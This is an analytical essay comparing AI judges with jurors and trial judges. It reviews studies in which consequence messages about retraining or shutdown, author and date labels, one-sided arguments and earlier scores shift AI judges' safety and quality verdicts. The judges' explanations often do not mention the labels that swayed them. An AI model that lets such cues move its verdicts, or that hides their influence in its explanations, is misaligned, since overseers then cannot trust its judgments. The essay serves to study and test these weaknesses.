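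Across HarmBench and WildGuard, the experiment has 72 combinations of judge, message, benchmark and type of response. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of them show leniency, and they calculate that the probability of getting so many by chance is below one in a thousand. But their definition of leniency includes combinations in which nothing changed. In their detailed tables, the unsafe rate fell in 46 combinations, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16, so 56 met that definition, not 58. Six of the unchanged combinations involve refusals that Qwen2.5-72B never called unsafe under the neutral prompt, so it could not have become more lenient about them.

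Excluding the unchanged cases, there were 46 falls and 16 rises, a split that would be very unlikely if each combination were an independent coin toss. But the combinations are not independent, because all three judges saw the same responses and the three messages share a single set of neutral verdicts. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in the neutral run, it would look lenient under all three messages.

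The pattern also differs between the benchmarks. On HarmBench, 30 of the 36 combinations became more lenient and 3 became stricter, while on WildGuard, 16 became more lenient and 13 became stricter. DeepSeek-R1, which produced the 9.8-point fall on HarmBench after the release message, became slightly stricter on all four types of WildGuard response after the same message. Across the two benchmarks, the paper gives average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points for the nine pairs of judge and message, but the figures in its detailed tables average out to falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

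The results on MT-Bench, which the count of 72 leaves out, follow another pattern. DeepSeek-V3 called 73.8% of the flawed answers unsafe under the neutral prompt and 61.3% after the release message, a larger fall than on HarmBench. But all three judges became stricter about refusals after every message. Refusing an ordinary question is unhelpful rather than dangerous, so a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" may not suit these responses well.

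The cause of the changes is somewhat uncertain. Gupta and colleagues describe the addition as one sentence, but the prompts in their appendix add two, under the heading "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". In the shutdown prompt, the first sentence calls the evaluation a critical safety audit and the second states the consequence. No condition included the first sentence without the second, so the official tone may account for part of the effect. DeepSeek-R1 also ran only once per condition, at a setting that makes its answers vary.

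The experiment shows that a statement about consequences can change verdicts, especially on ambiguous responses. It is weaker evidence that AI judges in general become lenient, because all three models date from 2024 or early 2025 and Gupta and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models. A developer using a newer judge can repeat the test cheaply or leave the consequences out of the prompt.

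### Labels for authors and dates

Germani and Spitale, writing in *Science Advances* in 2025, asked four language models how far they agreed with statements on social, political and health topics, and varied the stated source. The models' ratings were very similar when the prompt named no source. Attributing the same statement to a Chinese person lowered agreement in all four, most of all in DeepSeek's model. The fall from 95% to 15% mentioned earlier comes from this study. Nobody can sort these changes into harmful and helpful flips, because agreement with a political statement is partly a matter of opinion.

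In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested labels in a setting closer to ordinary AI judging. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the better text in 100 pairs of explanations from an online forum and 100 pairs of short stories. In some runs, the prompt attributed each text to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. In others, it dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and compared the choices.

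The dates had a large effect on GPT-4o. It chose the first explanation 72% of the time when that explanation was labeled 2025, and 42% when it was labeled 1950. For Gemini, the difference was 16 points. On stories, the differences were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Authorship labels caused Gemini's largest shift. It chose the first story 83% of the time when that story was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% when the labels were swapped.

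Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but they calculate it as the difference between two selection rates. This gives the net shift, so the true flip rate could be higher. At least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on explanations must have changed when the researchers swapped the dates. A swap also moves the favourable label from one text to the other, so it may have roughly twice the effect of adding a label to one text. GPT-4o preferred human explanations to machine-written ones by 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. The researchers rank the labels in the order expert, human, language model and unknown, but parts of that ranking rest on differences of this size.

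Some of these preferences are reasonable. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right. If the labels had been true, an AI judge could have given them a little weight, although a reader who can see the whole text should need them less. But the labels were invented, and the researchers did not score the verdicts against correct answers. The results therefore measure how strongly the judges reacted ($M$ in the earlier calculation), but not how strongly they should have.

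*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the story author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Education labels sometimes had a large effect. Swapping the "educated" and "uneducated" labels changed Qwen3-235B's selection rate for the first story by 74 points. Gender labels moved the rates by at most 6 points, with no consistent direction, and ethnicity labels by at most 8. One possible reason is that developers train models specifically to avoid gender and racial bias, but do less about dates and qualifications. The researchers did not test this.

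### Whether explanations reveal the influence

In *The Silent Judge*, none of the AI judges' explanations mentioned a label, even when the label had changed the verdict. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead, so engineers could not have found the problem by reading the explanations. The prompt may have encouraged the omission, since it asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, which a judge could take as a question about the text alone.

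The results from the six judges vary more. For each judge, the table shows the change in how often it chose the first text after the labels were swapped, and the share of its explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge and material | Labels | Change (points) | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated | 74 | 13% |
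| Gemma 3 27B, explanations | 2025 or 1950 | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, explanations | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B, explanations | Black or white author | 0 | 25% |

The dates strongly affected Claude 3 Haiku's choices, but its explanations never mentioned them. Qwen3-235B's explanations often mentioned the author's ethnicity, even though it had almost no net effect on the choices. An engineer who searched the explanations for labels would have missed the effect of the dates and might have wrongly flagged ethnicity as a problem. The same judges also mentioned labels much less often when comparing stories, even though the labels tended to have more effect there.

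*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that judges openly favoured answers with citations, including fake ones. A citation is part of the answer, so judges may treat it as a legitimate reason for a high score. An author's education is harder to defend as a reason, which could be why most judges did not mention it.

Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its verdicts and found no reference to the consequences in 4,560 judgments made after one of the three messages. They searched for keywords and phrases such as "retrain", "shut down" and "millions of users", so they could have missed references that were worded differently. Their search terms also included "production" and "consequence", which a model might easily use while discussing a request to make a drug or a weapon. A count of zero is therefore surprising, and reading a sample of the reasoning would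 help check whether the search worked. Most of the verdicts did not change, and in those cases there may have been no influence to report.

A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict does not. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to compare two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little reason to prefer either. Some prompts labelled one summary as a language model's and the other as an older summarising program's, some reversed those labels, and others attached a meaningless badge. When the verdict stayed the same, the explanations differed considerably from those written without labels.

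The size of that difference is uncertain. Tapwal and colleagues report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, without confidence intervals. Under their formula, a distance of 0.75 means that the numerical representations of the two explanations point in largely opposite directions, which would be strange for two short texts about the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure they also define.

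Their results on verdicts are also hard to interpret. With a simple prompt, the judges' choices moved in the direction the original labels favoured, but did not follow the labels when these were reversed. Seeing any label could have pushed the judges towards the same summary. In a further test, the researchers showed the reversed labels first and then the true ones, and the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Some of those changes may have been a response to being corrected, whatever the labels said.

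When someone challenges a verdict, Rule 606(b) bars most testimony from jurors about their deliberations and what affected their votes. The rule protects the privacy of the jury room and the finality of verdicts, and jurors may not know what influenced them anyway. An AI judge's explanation can suggest which labels to test, but a label's absence from the explanation isn't a reason to skip testing it.

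### When added text has little effect

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found much less sensitivity to irrelevant text. The researchers asked 13 AI judges whether requests to a chatbot were safe. They used 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, which many of the models would not have been trained on, and 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. For prompts that depended on a particular term, the researchers had a short explanation of it. The judges saw each prompt alone, with its own explanation, or with another prompt's explanation.

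The irrelevant explanations hardly affected the judges' overall F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a judge catches more unsafe prompts and raises fewer false alarms. The correct explanations raised the average score on the new slang by 0.06, or about 10%. They did not consistently help on the multilingual prompts, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms. Judges were also more likely to change their verdicts on prompts that contained rare words.

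Individual verdicts can change while the F1 score stays stable, and some did. On the multilingual prompts, the judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the items when they saw added text, relevant or not. Flips were about twice as common on the new slang. Verdicts varied even at the setting meant to make them repeatable, so Alloula and colleagues ran every condition five times, and some of the flips are probably ordinary variation. Some judges consistently changed their verdicts more often than others. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, one of the three models built specifically for safety checks, changed its verdicts most often in all four comparisons that the researchers ranked.

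These results are compatible with the large effects of labels. A definition of an unrelated slang term gives a judge no reason to call a request safe or unsafe, while a label such as "written by an expert" or "written in 1950" suggests a verdict. The tasks differ too. A judge's verdict on whether a request is dangerous may be stable, but it has less basis for choosing between two similar stories. Gupta and colleagues likewise found the largest shifts on ambiguous responses. Engineers should therefore include close cases in a paired test. They should also test the kinds of text their own pipeline inserts, because a test with random filler could make a judge look safer than it is.

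A judge that sticks to its own view can also fail to follow instructions. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe" in the prompt, a judge that followed the new rules would have changed more than 15% of its verdicts on the multilingual prompts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. They adapted more than twice as well when the researchers kept the new rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2". The judges evidently could apply the new rules, but the word "unsafe" seems to have made them revert to the definition they had learned in training. Developers who want a judge to resist stray text should check that it still responds to policy changes.

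### Sensitivity to the advocate

In court, the parties' arguments are meant to influence the decision, but a skilled lawyer may win a case that a weaker one would have lost on the same facts. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this effect in AI judges of legal disputes. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote short arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts with one argument from each side and chose a winner.

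Each advocate argued both sides of the cases at random, so an AI judge that ignored advocacy would let each of them win about half the time. For two advocates with $m_1$ and $m_2$ wins in $n$ contests, the study defines persuadability as

$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}.$$

$p_2$ is the distance between an advocate's win rate and an even split, so if one advocate wins 75% of the contests, $p_2$ is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

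Better legal argument may explain part of this. When two copies of the same advocate competed, the copy that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their ratings are not a firm standard.

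The order of the arguments also affected verdicts, although it has no legal significance. When Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the two sides in the opposite order, between 11% and 58% of the outcomes changed, depending on the judge. The lowest figure was for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro after the main experiment, so the researchers used 3.1 Pro instead and had to rerun the original order with it too.

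GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the highest figure, although it had looked like the least persuadable judge in the main experiment. This seems to be because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. If a judge chooses almost at random, each advocate wins about half the time and $p_2$ is close to zero, as it would be for a judge with firm, well-founded views.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers first asked each judge to decide the cases from the facts alone. They then gave it the facts again with an argument for the side it had rejected and no reply from the other side. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its decision 82% of the time. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did so between 7% and 19% of the time, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models between 72% and 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision much more often when the prompt also included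 its own earlier answer. With the larger of its two reasoning budgets, its rate rose from 11% to 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this increase to models' tendency to agree with the user.

The one-sided test is closer to most automated oversight than the two-sided test between advocates, because an agent that explains its own work usually has no opponent. A developer who chose a judge for its low score in the two-sided test could end up with GPT-5-nano, even though most of the one-sided arguments swayed it.

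## Whether people can disregard what they have heard

The rules of evidence cannot keep everything from a jury. A witness may blurt out that the defendant has been in prison, or a newspaper may print a confession that the trial judge later excludes. The judge can declare a mistrial and start again with new jurors, but that is expensive, so judges usually tell the jurors to ignore the information instead.

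### Instructions and the presumption that they work

Judges give an instruction to disregard when jurors have heard evidence they should not have heard at all, and a limiting instruction when jurors may use evidence only in some ways, as with the earlier conviction in Old Chief's trial. Under Rule 105 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the trial judge must give a limiting instruction if a party asks in time, but some lawyers prefer not to ask. According to a textbook that Wistrich and colleagues quote, the instruction may remind jurors of the evidence and suggest a use for it that they had not thought of.

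Courts presume that jurors follow these instructions. One federal appeals court said it would drop the presumption only if jurors very probably could not comply and the effect on the defendant was likely to be devastating. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court defended the presumption as a practical compromise between the interests of the state and the defendant, rather than as a certain truth about jurors. Courts make the same presumption about trial judges who sit without a jury.

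Some well-known American judges did not believe that jurors could disregard what they had heard. Learned Hand wrote in 1932 that a limiting instruction called for "a mental gymnastic" beyond the powers of jurors or anybody else. In *Krulewitch v. United States* (1949), Justice Robert Jackson called the assumption that instructions could overcome prejudice naive, and said all practising lawyers knew it to be "unmitigated fiction". Hand still accepted such instructions as necessary. In 1956 he upheld a conviction that depended on one, though he called the instruction a placebo.

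The Supreme Court affirmed that decision, then changed its mind in *Bruton v. United States* (1968). Prosecutors had tried George Bruton and William Evans together for an armed postal robbery. A postal inspector testified that Evans had confessed and had named Bruton as his accomplice. The confession was hearsay against Bruton, so the trial judge told the jurors to use it only against Evans. Evans did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not question him about it. The Court held that the risk that jurors would use the confession against Bruton was too great despite the instruction, and that the trial had violated his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. Four years earlier, in *Jackson v. Denno*, the Court had similarly refused to trust jurors to ignore a defendant's own confession if it turned out to be involuntary.

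Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Bruton*, observed that people often set aside supposed facts that bear on a decision because they have good reason to doubt the source. The experiments described below give his observation some support, but it does not apply to evidence that jurors have every reason to believe.

*Bruton* is an exception, and prosecutors can often avoid it by editing the other defendant's name out of the confession. The presumption still applies to most evidence, but courts do not follow it consistently. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes the case of John Poole, who received a life sentence at eighteen. Poole argued on appeal that his lawyer should have objected when the jury heard a statement by his uncle that incriminated Poole. The court rejected the argument, partly because an instruction to disregard the statement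 would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it.

### Experiments on jurors

To find out whether an instruction works, researchers need three groups of mock jurors. One group never hears the disputed evidence, another hears it as ordinary evidence, and the last hears it and receives an instruction to ignore it. If $c$, $a$ and $d$ are the conviction rates in these groups, the share of the evidence's effect that the instruction removes is

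$$R=\frac{a-d}{a-c}.$$

An instruction that works perfectly gives $R=1$, and one that does nothing gives $R=0$. A negative value means that the instruction increased the evidence's effect. A value above 1 means that jurors became more favourable to the defendant than if they had never heard the evidence.

In one of the earliest experiments, the University of Chicago's jury project played a recording of an invented trial to thirty mock juries in the 1950s. A driver who was fairly clearly at fault had injured a woman in a collision. Juries that heard he had no insurance awarded her $33,000 on average, and juries that heard he was insured awarded $37,000. When the driver's lawyer objected to the mention of insurance and the judge told the jury to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000. The researcher, Dale Broeder, concluded that the objection and instruction had emphasized the insurance.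 But each of the three groups had only about ten juries if the groups were equal, so one or two generous juries could move an average by several thousand dollars. The juries in the lowest group also knew that the driver would have to pay the award himself, so their average may be lower than that of juries who heard nothing about insurance.

Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers published a more informative experiment in 1997. College students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The evidence was weak, and only 24% of the students convicted him. When the file also included a wiretapped call in which he incriminated himself, 79% convicted. Two further groups read about the call and were told to disregard it. Among those told that the police had recorded it without a warrant, 55% still convicted. Among those told that the recording was too unclear for anyone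 to be sure what he said, 24% convicted, the same rate as in the group that never read about the call.

In a non-courtroom experiment by Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt (1994), an accomplice said unkind things about a teaching assistant. She then told some participants to forget the remarks because she shouldn't have made them, and told others that she had been thinking of someone else. Participants later rated the teaching assistant's niceness on a scale from one to ten. The table applies the formula to all three experiments, using figures that Wistrich and colleagues collected.

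| Experiment | Not exposed | Exposed, no instruction | Exposed, told to ignore it | Share of effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap, "no warrant" | 24% | 79% | 55% | 44% |
| Wiretap, "inaudible" | 24% | 79% | 24% | 100% |
| Assistant, "I shouldn't have told you" | 9.33 | 6.58 | 6.71 | 5% |
| Assistant, "it was someone else" | 9.33 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 55% |
| Insurance | $33,000 | $37,000 | $46,000 | −225% |

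In both experiments that varied the reason for disregarding information, people set it aside more readily if they learned that it was wrong or unreliable. They may have been weighing the evidence correctly rather than disregarding it. A recording that nobody can make out has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so jurors should give it almost no weight even without an instruction. But a clear recording made without a warrant is as strong as any other clear recording, so a judge who tells jurors to disregard it is asking them to act as though they did not know something they know.

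Steven Fein and colleagues (1997) also gave mock jurors a reason to suspect the motives behind incriminating material. In one experiment, a newspaper article quoted a defence lawyer who questioned why the press was printing it. In another, the defence lawyer objected to the material and questioned the prosecutor's motive for introducing it. Sandberg and colleagues report that the suspicious jurors reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never seen the material. An instruction to disregard the material made little difference to jurors who had not been made suspicious. A trial judge could not use this method, because questioning one side's motives would make the judge appear biased and give that side grounds for appeal.

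Explaining why evidence is inadmissible does not always help jurors disregard it. Kerri Pickel (1995) tested instructions to disregard hearsay and an earlier conviction, with and without a legal reason for the ruling. Jurors ignored the hearsay whether or not the trial judge gave a reason, but they ignored the conviction only if the judge gave none. Explaining why a conviction is prejudicial may keep jurors thinking about it without giving them any reason to doubt that it happened.

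### Sklansky's case for imperfect instructions

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and that instructions to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. They described the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". It was larger when the judge gave no reason or said that the police had obtained the evidence illegally, and smaller when the judge called the evidence unreliable, irrelevant or hearsay. A general reminder at the end of the trial was also associated with a smaller effect.

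Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* cites the meta-analysis as proof that general limiting instructions are inadequate, while Sklansky cites it as evidence that instructions work, though imperfectly. Both descriptions fit the findings, since an instruction that removes half of an effect has partly worked but still leaves a defendant worse off.

Sklansky also reviewed 33 published experiments and found that instructions worked in some, failed in others and backfired in a few. Almost none of the specific results had been replicated. He argues that several common flaws make instructions look less effective than they are. Some researchers compared jurors who received an instruction only with jurors who never heard the evidence. In terms of the formula, they measured $d$ and $c$ but not $a$, so they could tell whether an instruction removed all of the evidence's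 effect but not whether it removed any of it. With that design, the "no warrant" instruction in the wiretap experiment would look like a failure, because 55% is far above 24%. The comparison with 79% shows that it removed almost half of the effect.

Other experiments used instructions that hardly made sense. In a study of a bank robbery trial, the judge told jurors to use the defendant's earlier conviction only to help decide who had robbed the bank. A juror could follow that instruction and still reason that a man who had robbed before had probably done it again. Researchers also sometimes treated the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that an instruction had no effect, when their samples may have been too small to show one.

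Most of the experiments left out deliberation, in which jurors must give reasons to one another and can object when someone mentions forbidden evidence. Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction to ignore a police officer's testimony seemed fully effective for juries that deliberated, but only partly effective for people who decided alone. The deliberating jurors changed their verdicts but not their private beliefs about guilt. An experiment that measures only beliefs could therefore miss an effect on verdicts. However, Wistrich and colleagues cite a Canadian experiment in which discussion increased the influence of inadmissible evidence.

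Later writers have sometimes misreported findings that instructions to disregard evidence work. In 1973, researchers at the London School of Economics found that evidence of a similar earlier conviction made mock jurors more likely to convict, but that an instruction to disregard it removed the effect in both a theft trial and a rape trial. Sklansky found later papers claiming that the instruction had worked in only one of the trials, had reduced the effect only slightly, or had done nothing.

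Sklansky's central argument is that critics confuse forgetting with disregarding. Nobody can choose to forget a confession, but a juror can remember it and still base a vote on the other evidence. Law depends on this ability, because legal rules constantly require people to count some facts and leave out others. Sklansky also thinks that courts could manage without the presumption. If trial judges assumed that instructions failed, they would have to declare more mistrials and stop admitting evidence for limited purposes when the forbidden use was too dangerous. But most mistakes about evidence are harmless even without an instruction. Researchers who watched jury deliberations in fifty civil trials in Arizona also found that limiting instructions were rare and seldom concerned anything important.

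This persuasively answers the claim that instructions are useless, but the case that they work well is weaker. Experiments in which an instruction seemed to remove the whole effect also depend on finding no significant difference, this time between $d$ and $c$, so small samples can make instructions look more effective than they are. Sklansky suggests that journals have favoured studies in which instructions failed. This is plausible, but he infers it from how research generally works and from the researchers' attitudes.

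### Experiments on trial judges

In a 1994 experiment, Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos found that inadmissible evidence influenced trial judges about as much as jurors. Some participants learned that a company had made safety improvements after an accident and that evidence of the improvements was inadmissible. But the judges had only learned of a colleague's ruling to exclude the evidence, and people may find it easier to respect a ruling they have made themselves.

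Wistrich and colleagues therefore asked trial judges to make most of the admissibility rulings in their experiments. They recruited 265 judges at five training conferences and gave them written cases to decide as if sitting without a jury. For each case, some of the judges also received a piece of inadmissible information. Where judges had to rule on whether to admit it, the right-hand column below includes only those who excluded it. The settlement case instead included a reminder that the information was inadmissible.

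| Inadmissible information | Decision | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $175,000 settlement demand | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| $10 million settlement demand | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Claimant's talk with his lawyer | Found for claimant | 56% | 29% |
| Sexual history of alleged victim | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
| Claimant's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
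| Facts the prosecutor had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | Found grounds for search | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after request for a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The settlement case concerned a teacher who had lost his right arm when a delivery truck hit him. Some of the judges learned what he had demanded in failed settlement talks, and their awards moved towards that figure. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to start from any available number and adjust too little. The averages overstate the typical change because a few awards were very high. The low demand reduced the median award from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high demand raised it from $700,000 to $1 million. The averages are also not very precise, since they differed by nearly $600,000 between the two groups that heard no figure, even though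 those groups had read almost identical files. Still, the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups was statistically significant for both demands.

In the contract case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised to credit him as a producer. A recording of him talking to his lawyer showed that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Of the judges who never heard the recording, 25 out of 45 found for him, compared with 7 out of 24 of those who ruled that it was privileged. In the sexual assault case, information about the woman's past behaviour had a similar effect on judges who had excluded it. Some judges admitted the disputed evidence, so those who excluded it were not a random sample, but this doesn't explain the results. Among all the judges exposed to the evidence, including those who admitted it, 28% found for the consultant and 17% convicted in the assault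 case. These rates are even further from those of the judges who were never exposed to it.

In the sentencing case, a drug dealer had agreed to help prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them against him. He revealed that he had helped to make methamphetamine and that his cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend had tested it. The researchers excluded one judge in the comparison group who went below the legal range, and the other 12 all gave the minimum sentence of 78 months. Of the 13 judges who heard the new facts and refused to count them, only 6 gave the minimum. The old fraud convictions had the weakest effect of the five. Awards were lower in that case, but the difference was only marginally significant, since chance alone would produce one that large 7.5% of the time.

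The two remaining cases turned out differently. In one, a police officer thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine near a parked car. Some judges decided whether he had good enough grounds for a search warrant. Others learned that he had searched the car without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and they decided whether the evidence was admissible. The two groups gave nearly the same answer. This is surprising because people usually overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, and earlier studies had found this hindsight bias in judges. In the other case, police kept questioning a robbery suspect after he had twice asked for a lawyer, and he wrote a confession with details that only the robber would know. Of the 54 judges who read it, 53 excluded it, and they convicted him about as often as judges who had not seen it.

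Wistrich and colleagues doubt that the constitutional rights involved in both cases explain the results, since judges also take the attorney–client privilege seriously. They suggest that the prospect of an appeal may matter more. A higher court could well review a conviction or a finding that a search was lawful, but it would rarely disturb an award of damages or a sentence within the legal range, and it could not reverse an acquittal. Trial judges may also decide cases that depend on an officer's sense of smell by habit, without estimating how likely the search was to succeed. In the confession case, they may have known that the confession was affecting them and demanded stronger proof to compensate.

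No experiment in the set separates these explanations, and the judges may have been influenced more than the results suggest. In these two cases, the researchers had about a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only a 20% to 26% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. It is also easier to let a guilty man go in a hypothetical case than in a real one.

Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who supervises settlement talks should not decide the same case. Some judges in the study seem to have thought similarly. In the contract case, one drew an extra box on the questionnaire, labelled it "recuse self" and ticked it.

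### Why disregarding is difficult

One explanation is that trying to suppress a thought keeps it in mind. To check that you are not thinking about something, you have to remember what it is. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, who called this an ironic process, asked students not to think of a white bear. They thought of one more than once a minute, and afterwards, when free to think about anything, they thought of bears more often than students who had not tried to suppress the idea. If this happens to jurors, instructions to disregard evidence should fail most often when jurors are tired or busy with other, complicated evidence, and the reason for the exclusion should make little difference.

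Reactance is a more wilful response, in which people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom may try to reassert it. A juror may therefore pay more attention to evidence because the trial judge has forbidden it. If so, a forceful instruction should work less well than a mild one. Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery (1977) found that mock jurors ignored inadmissible police testimony after a simple ruling but not after a strong warning. However, the legal objection in the mock case was so odd that jurors may just have found the warning unreasonable. Reactance also does not easily explain the behaviour of trial judges who had excluded the evidence themselves, since nobody had restricted their freedom.

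A third possibility is that the evidence has already changed how jurors understand everything else. Many psychologists believe that jurors build a story from the evidence and then interpret new details to fit it. A juror who hears about a confession on the first day may see a defendant's nervousness on the second day as a sign of guilt. Setting the confession aside later does not automatically restore the innocent reading. Lee Ross and colleagues found something similar in 1975 when they asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false scores. Even after the students learned that the scores meant nothing, those with high scores expected to do better at a real version of the task than those with low scores. If this account is right, an early instruction should work better than a late one, and discrediting the information should weaken its effect without removing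 it completely, as happened with the remarks about the teaching assistant. Sklansky replies that jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new evidence arrives, so they may also be able to remove a piece of evidence from the story.

Finally, jurors may understand the instruction but decide not to follow it because they want to reach the right result. If so, they would ignore unreliable evidence but keep using evidence that is reliable but illegally obtained. The wiretap experiment fits this prediction closely, since both groups of students read about the same call and only the reason for excluding it differed. William Thompson and colleagues (1981) found that mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence for the prosecution but not for the defence, which would make sense if they were more worried about convicting an innocent person than about breaking a rule.

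The settlement case is harder to explain this way. It is hard to see what idea of justice would lead a trial judge to award a man less for a lost arm because he had asked for $175,000, and more because he had asked for $10 million. There is probably more than one cause, and the causes call for different remedies. A better explanation might persuade a juror who is unwilling to comply, but it won't help a trial judge who hasn't noticed that a number influenced their estimate.

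### A combined remedy

Sandberg and colleagues tried to improve the standard instruction by adding four measures drawn from this research. Participants read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was an old criminal conviction. In the added measures, the defence lawyer questioned why the prosecutor had mentioned it, the trial judge explained why it was inadmissible, jurors promised at the start to disregard such evidence, and jurors advised future jurors on how to do so.

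In the first experiment, researchers divided 322 people among all 16 combinations of the four measures, about 20 to each. This factorial design let them test each measure separately and in combination with the others. No measure had a significant effect alone. Of the 15 effects tested, only the interaction of all four measures was significant (p = 0.03). If none of the measures did anything, the chance of at least one significant result in 15 independent tests would be more than half.

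Sandberg and colleagues also misinterpret the result. They coded each measure as +1 when present and −1 when absent, then multiplied the four codes to represent the interaction. The product is +1 both when all four measures are present and when all four are absent, so the interaction raises the acquittal rate equally in both groups and cannot show that the full package is better than none of it. They report that acquittals rose from 48% with the instruction alone to 60% with the package. Under their coding, however, the 48% is roughly the average across all 16 groups. Their published coefficients imply about 54% for the instruction alone, so the package added around 6 points, or about one person in a group of 20.

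The second experiment tested the package more directly on 624 new participants.

| Group | Participants | Convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Never read about the old conviction | 161 | 43.5% |
| Read about it, no objection | 152 | 44.7% |
| Read about it, standard instruction | 155 | 46.5% |
| Read about it, instruction and all four measures | 156 | 37.2% |

Jurors given the package convicted at a rate 6.3 points lower than jurors who had never read about the old conviction, although chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The overall differences among the four groups were not statistically significant. The package did significantly better than the standard instruction only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.049). The usual two-tailed test gives p = 0.098. Sandberg and colleagues write that jurors with the standard instruction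 were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The conviction rate was 1.25 times as high.

The larger difficulty is that hearing about the old conviction raised the conviction rate by only about one point, so there was almost no bias for an instruction to remove. If the package did lower the rate, it must have done something other than cancel the effect of the evidence. The defence lawyer's speech is a likely cause, because it suggested that the prosecutor had brought up the old conviction to make up for a weak case. That is an argument for acquittal whether or not jurors are biased. Testing a group that heard a similar attack on the prosecution's case, but never learned of the conviction, would have shown how much of the difference came from the argument.

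## Telling an AI judge to ignore information

A developer who finds an earlier score in an AI judge's prompt can leave it there and add a line telling the judge to ignore it. This takes a minute and needs no change to the software that fills in the prompt template. It assumes that the AI judge will follow the instruction, as courts assume jurors will. In experiments published in 2026, language models followed such instructions unevenly, although their training to follow instructions might seem to make them better suited to this than jurors.

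### An earlier score in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues first measured how an earlier score affected judges that were given no instructions about it. They used GPT-5.2 to write 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight AI judges scored every answer from 0 to 5 under three prompts. One prompt gave no history, another described the answer as a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4. Each judge scored each answer 100 times per prompt at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. Of the 192,000 scoring attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score.

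The table compares the prompt containing the earlier score with the prompt that gave no history.

| AI judge | Change in average score | Change in share of answers passed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
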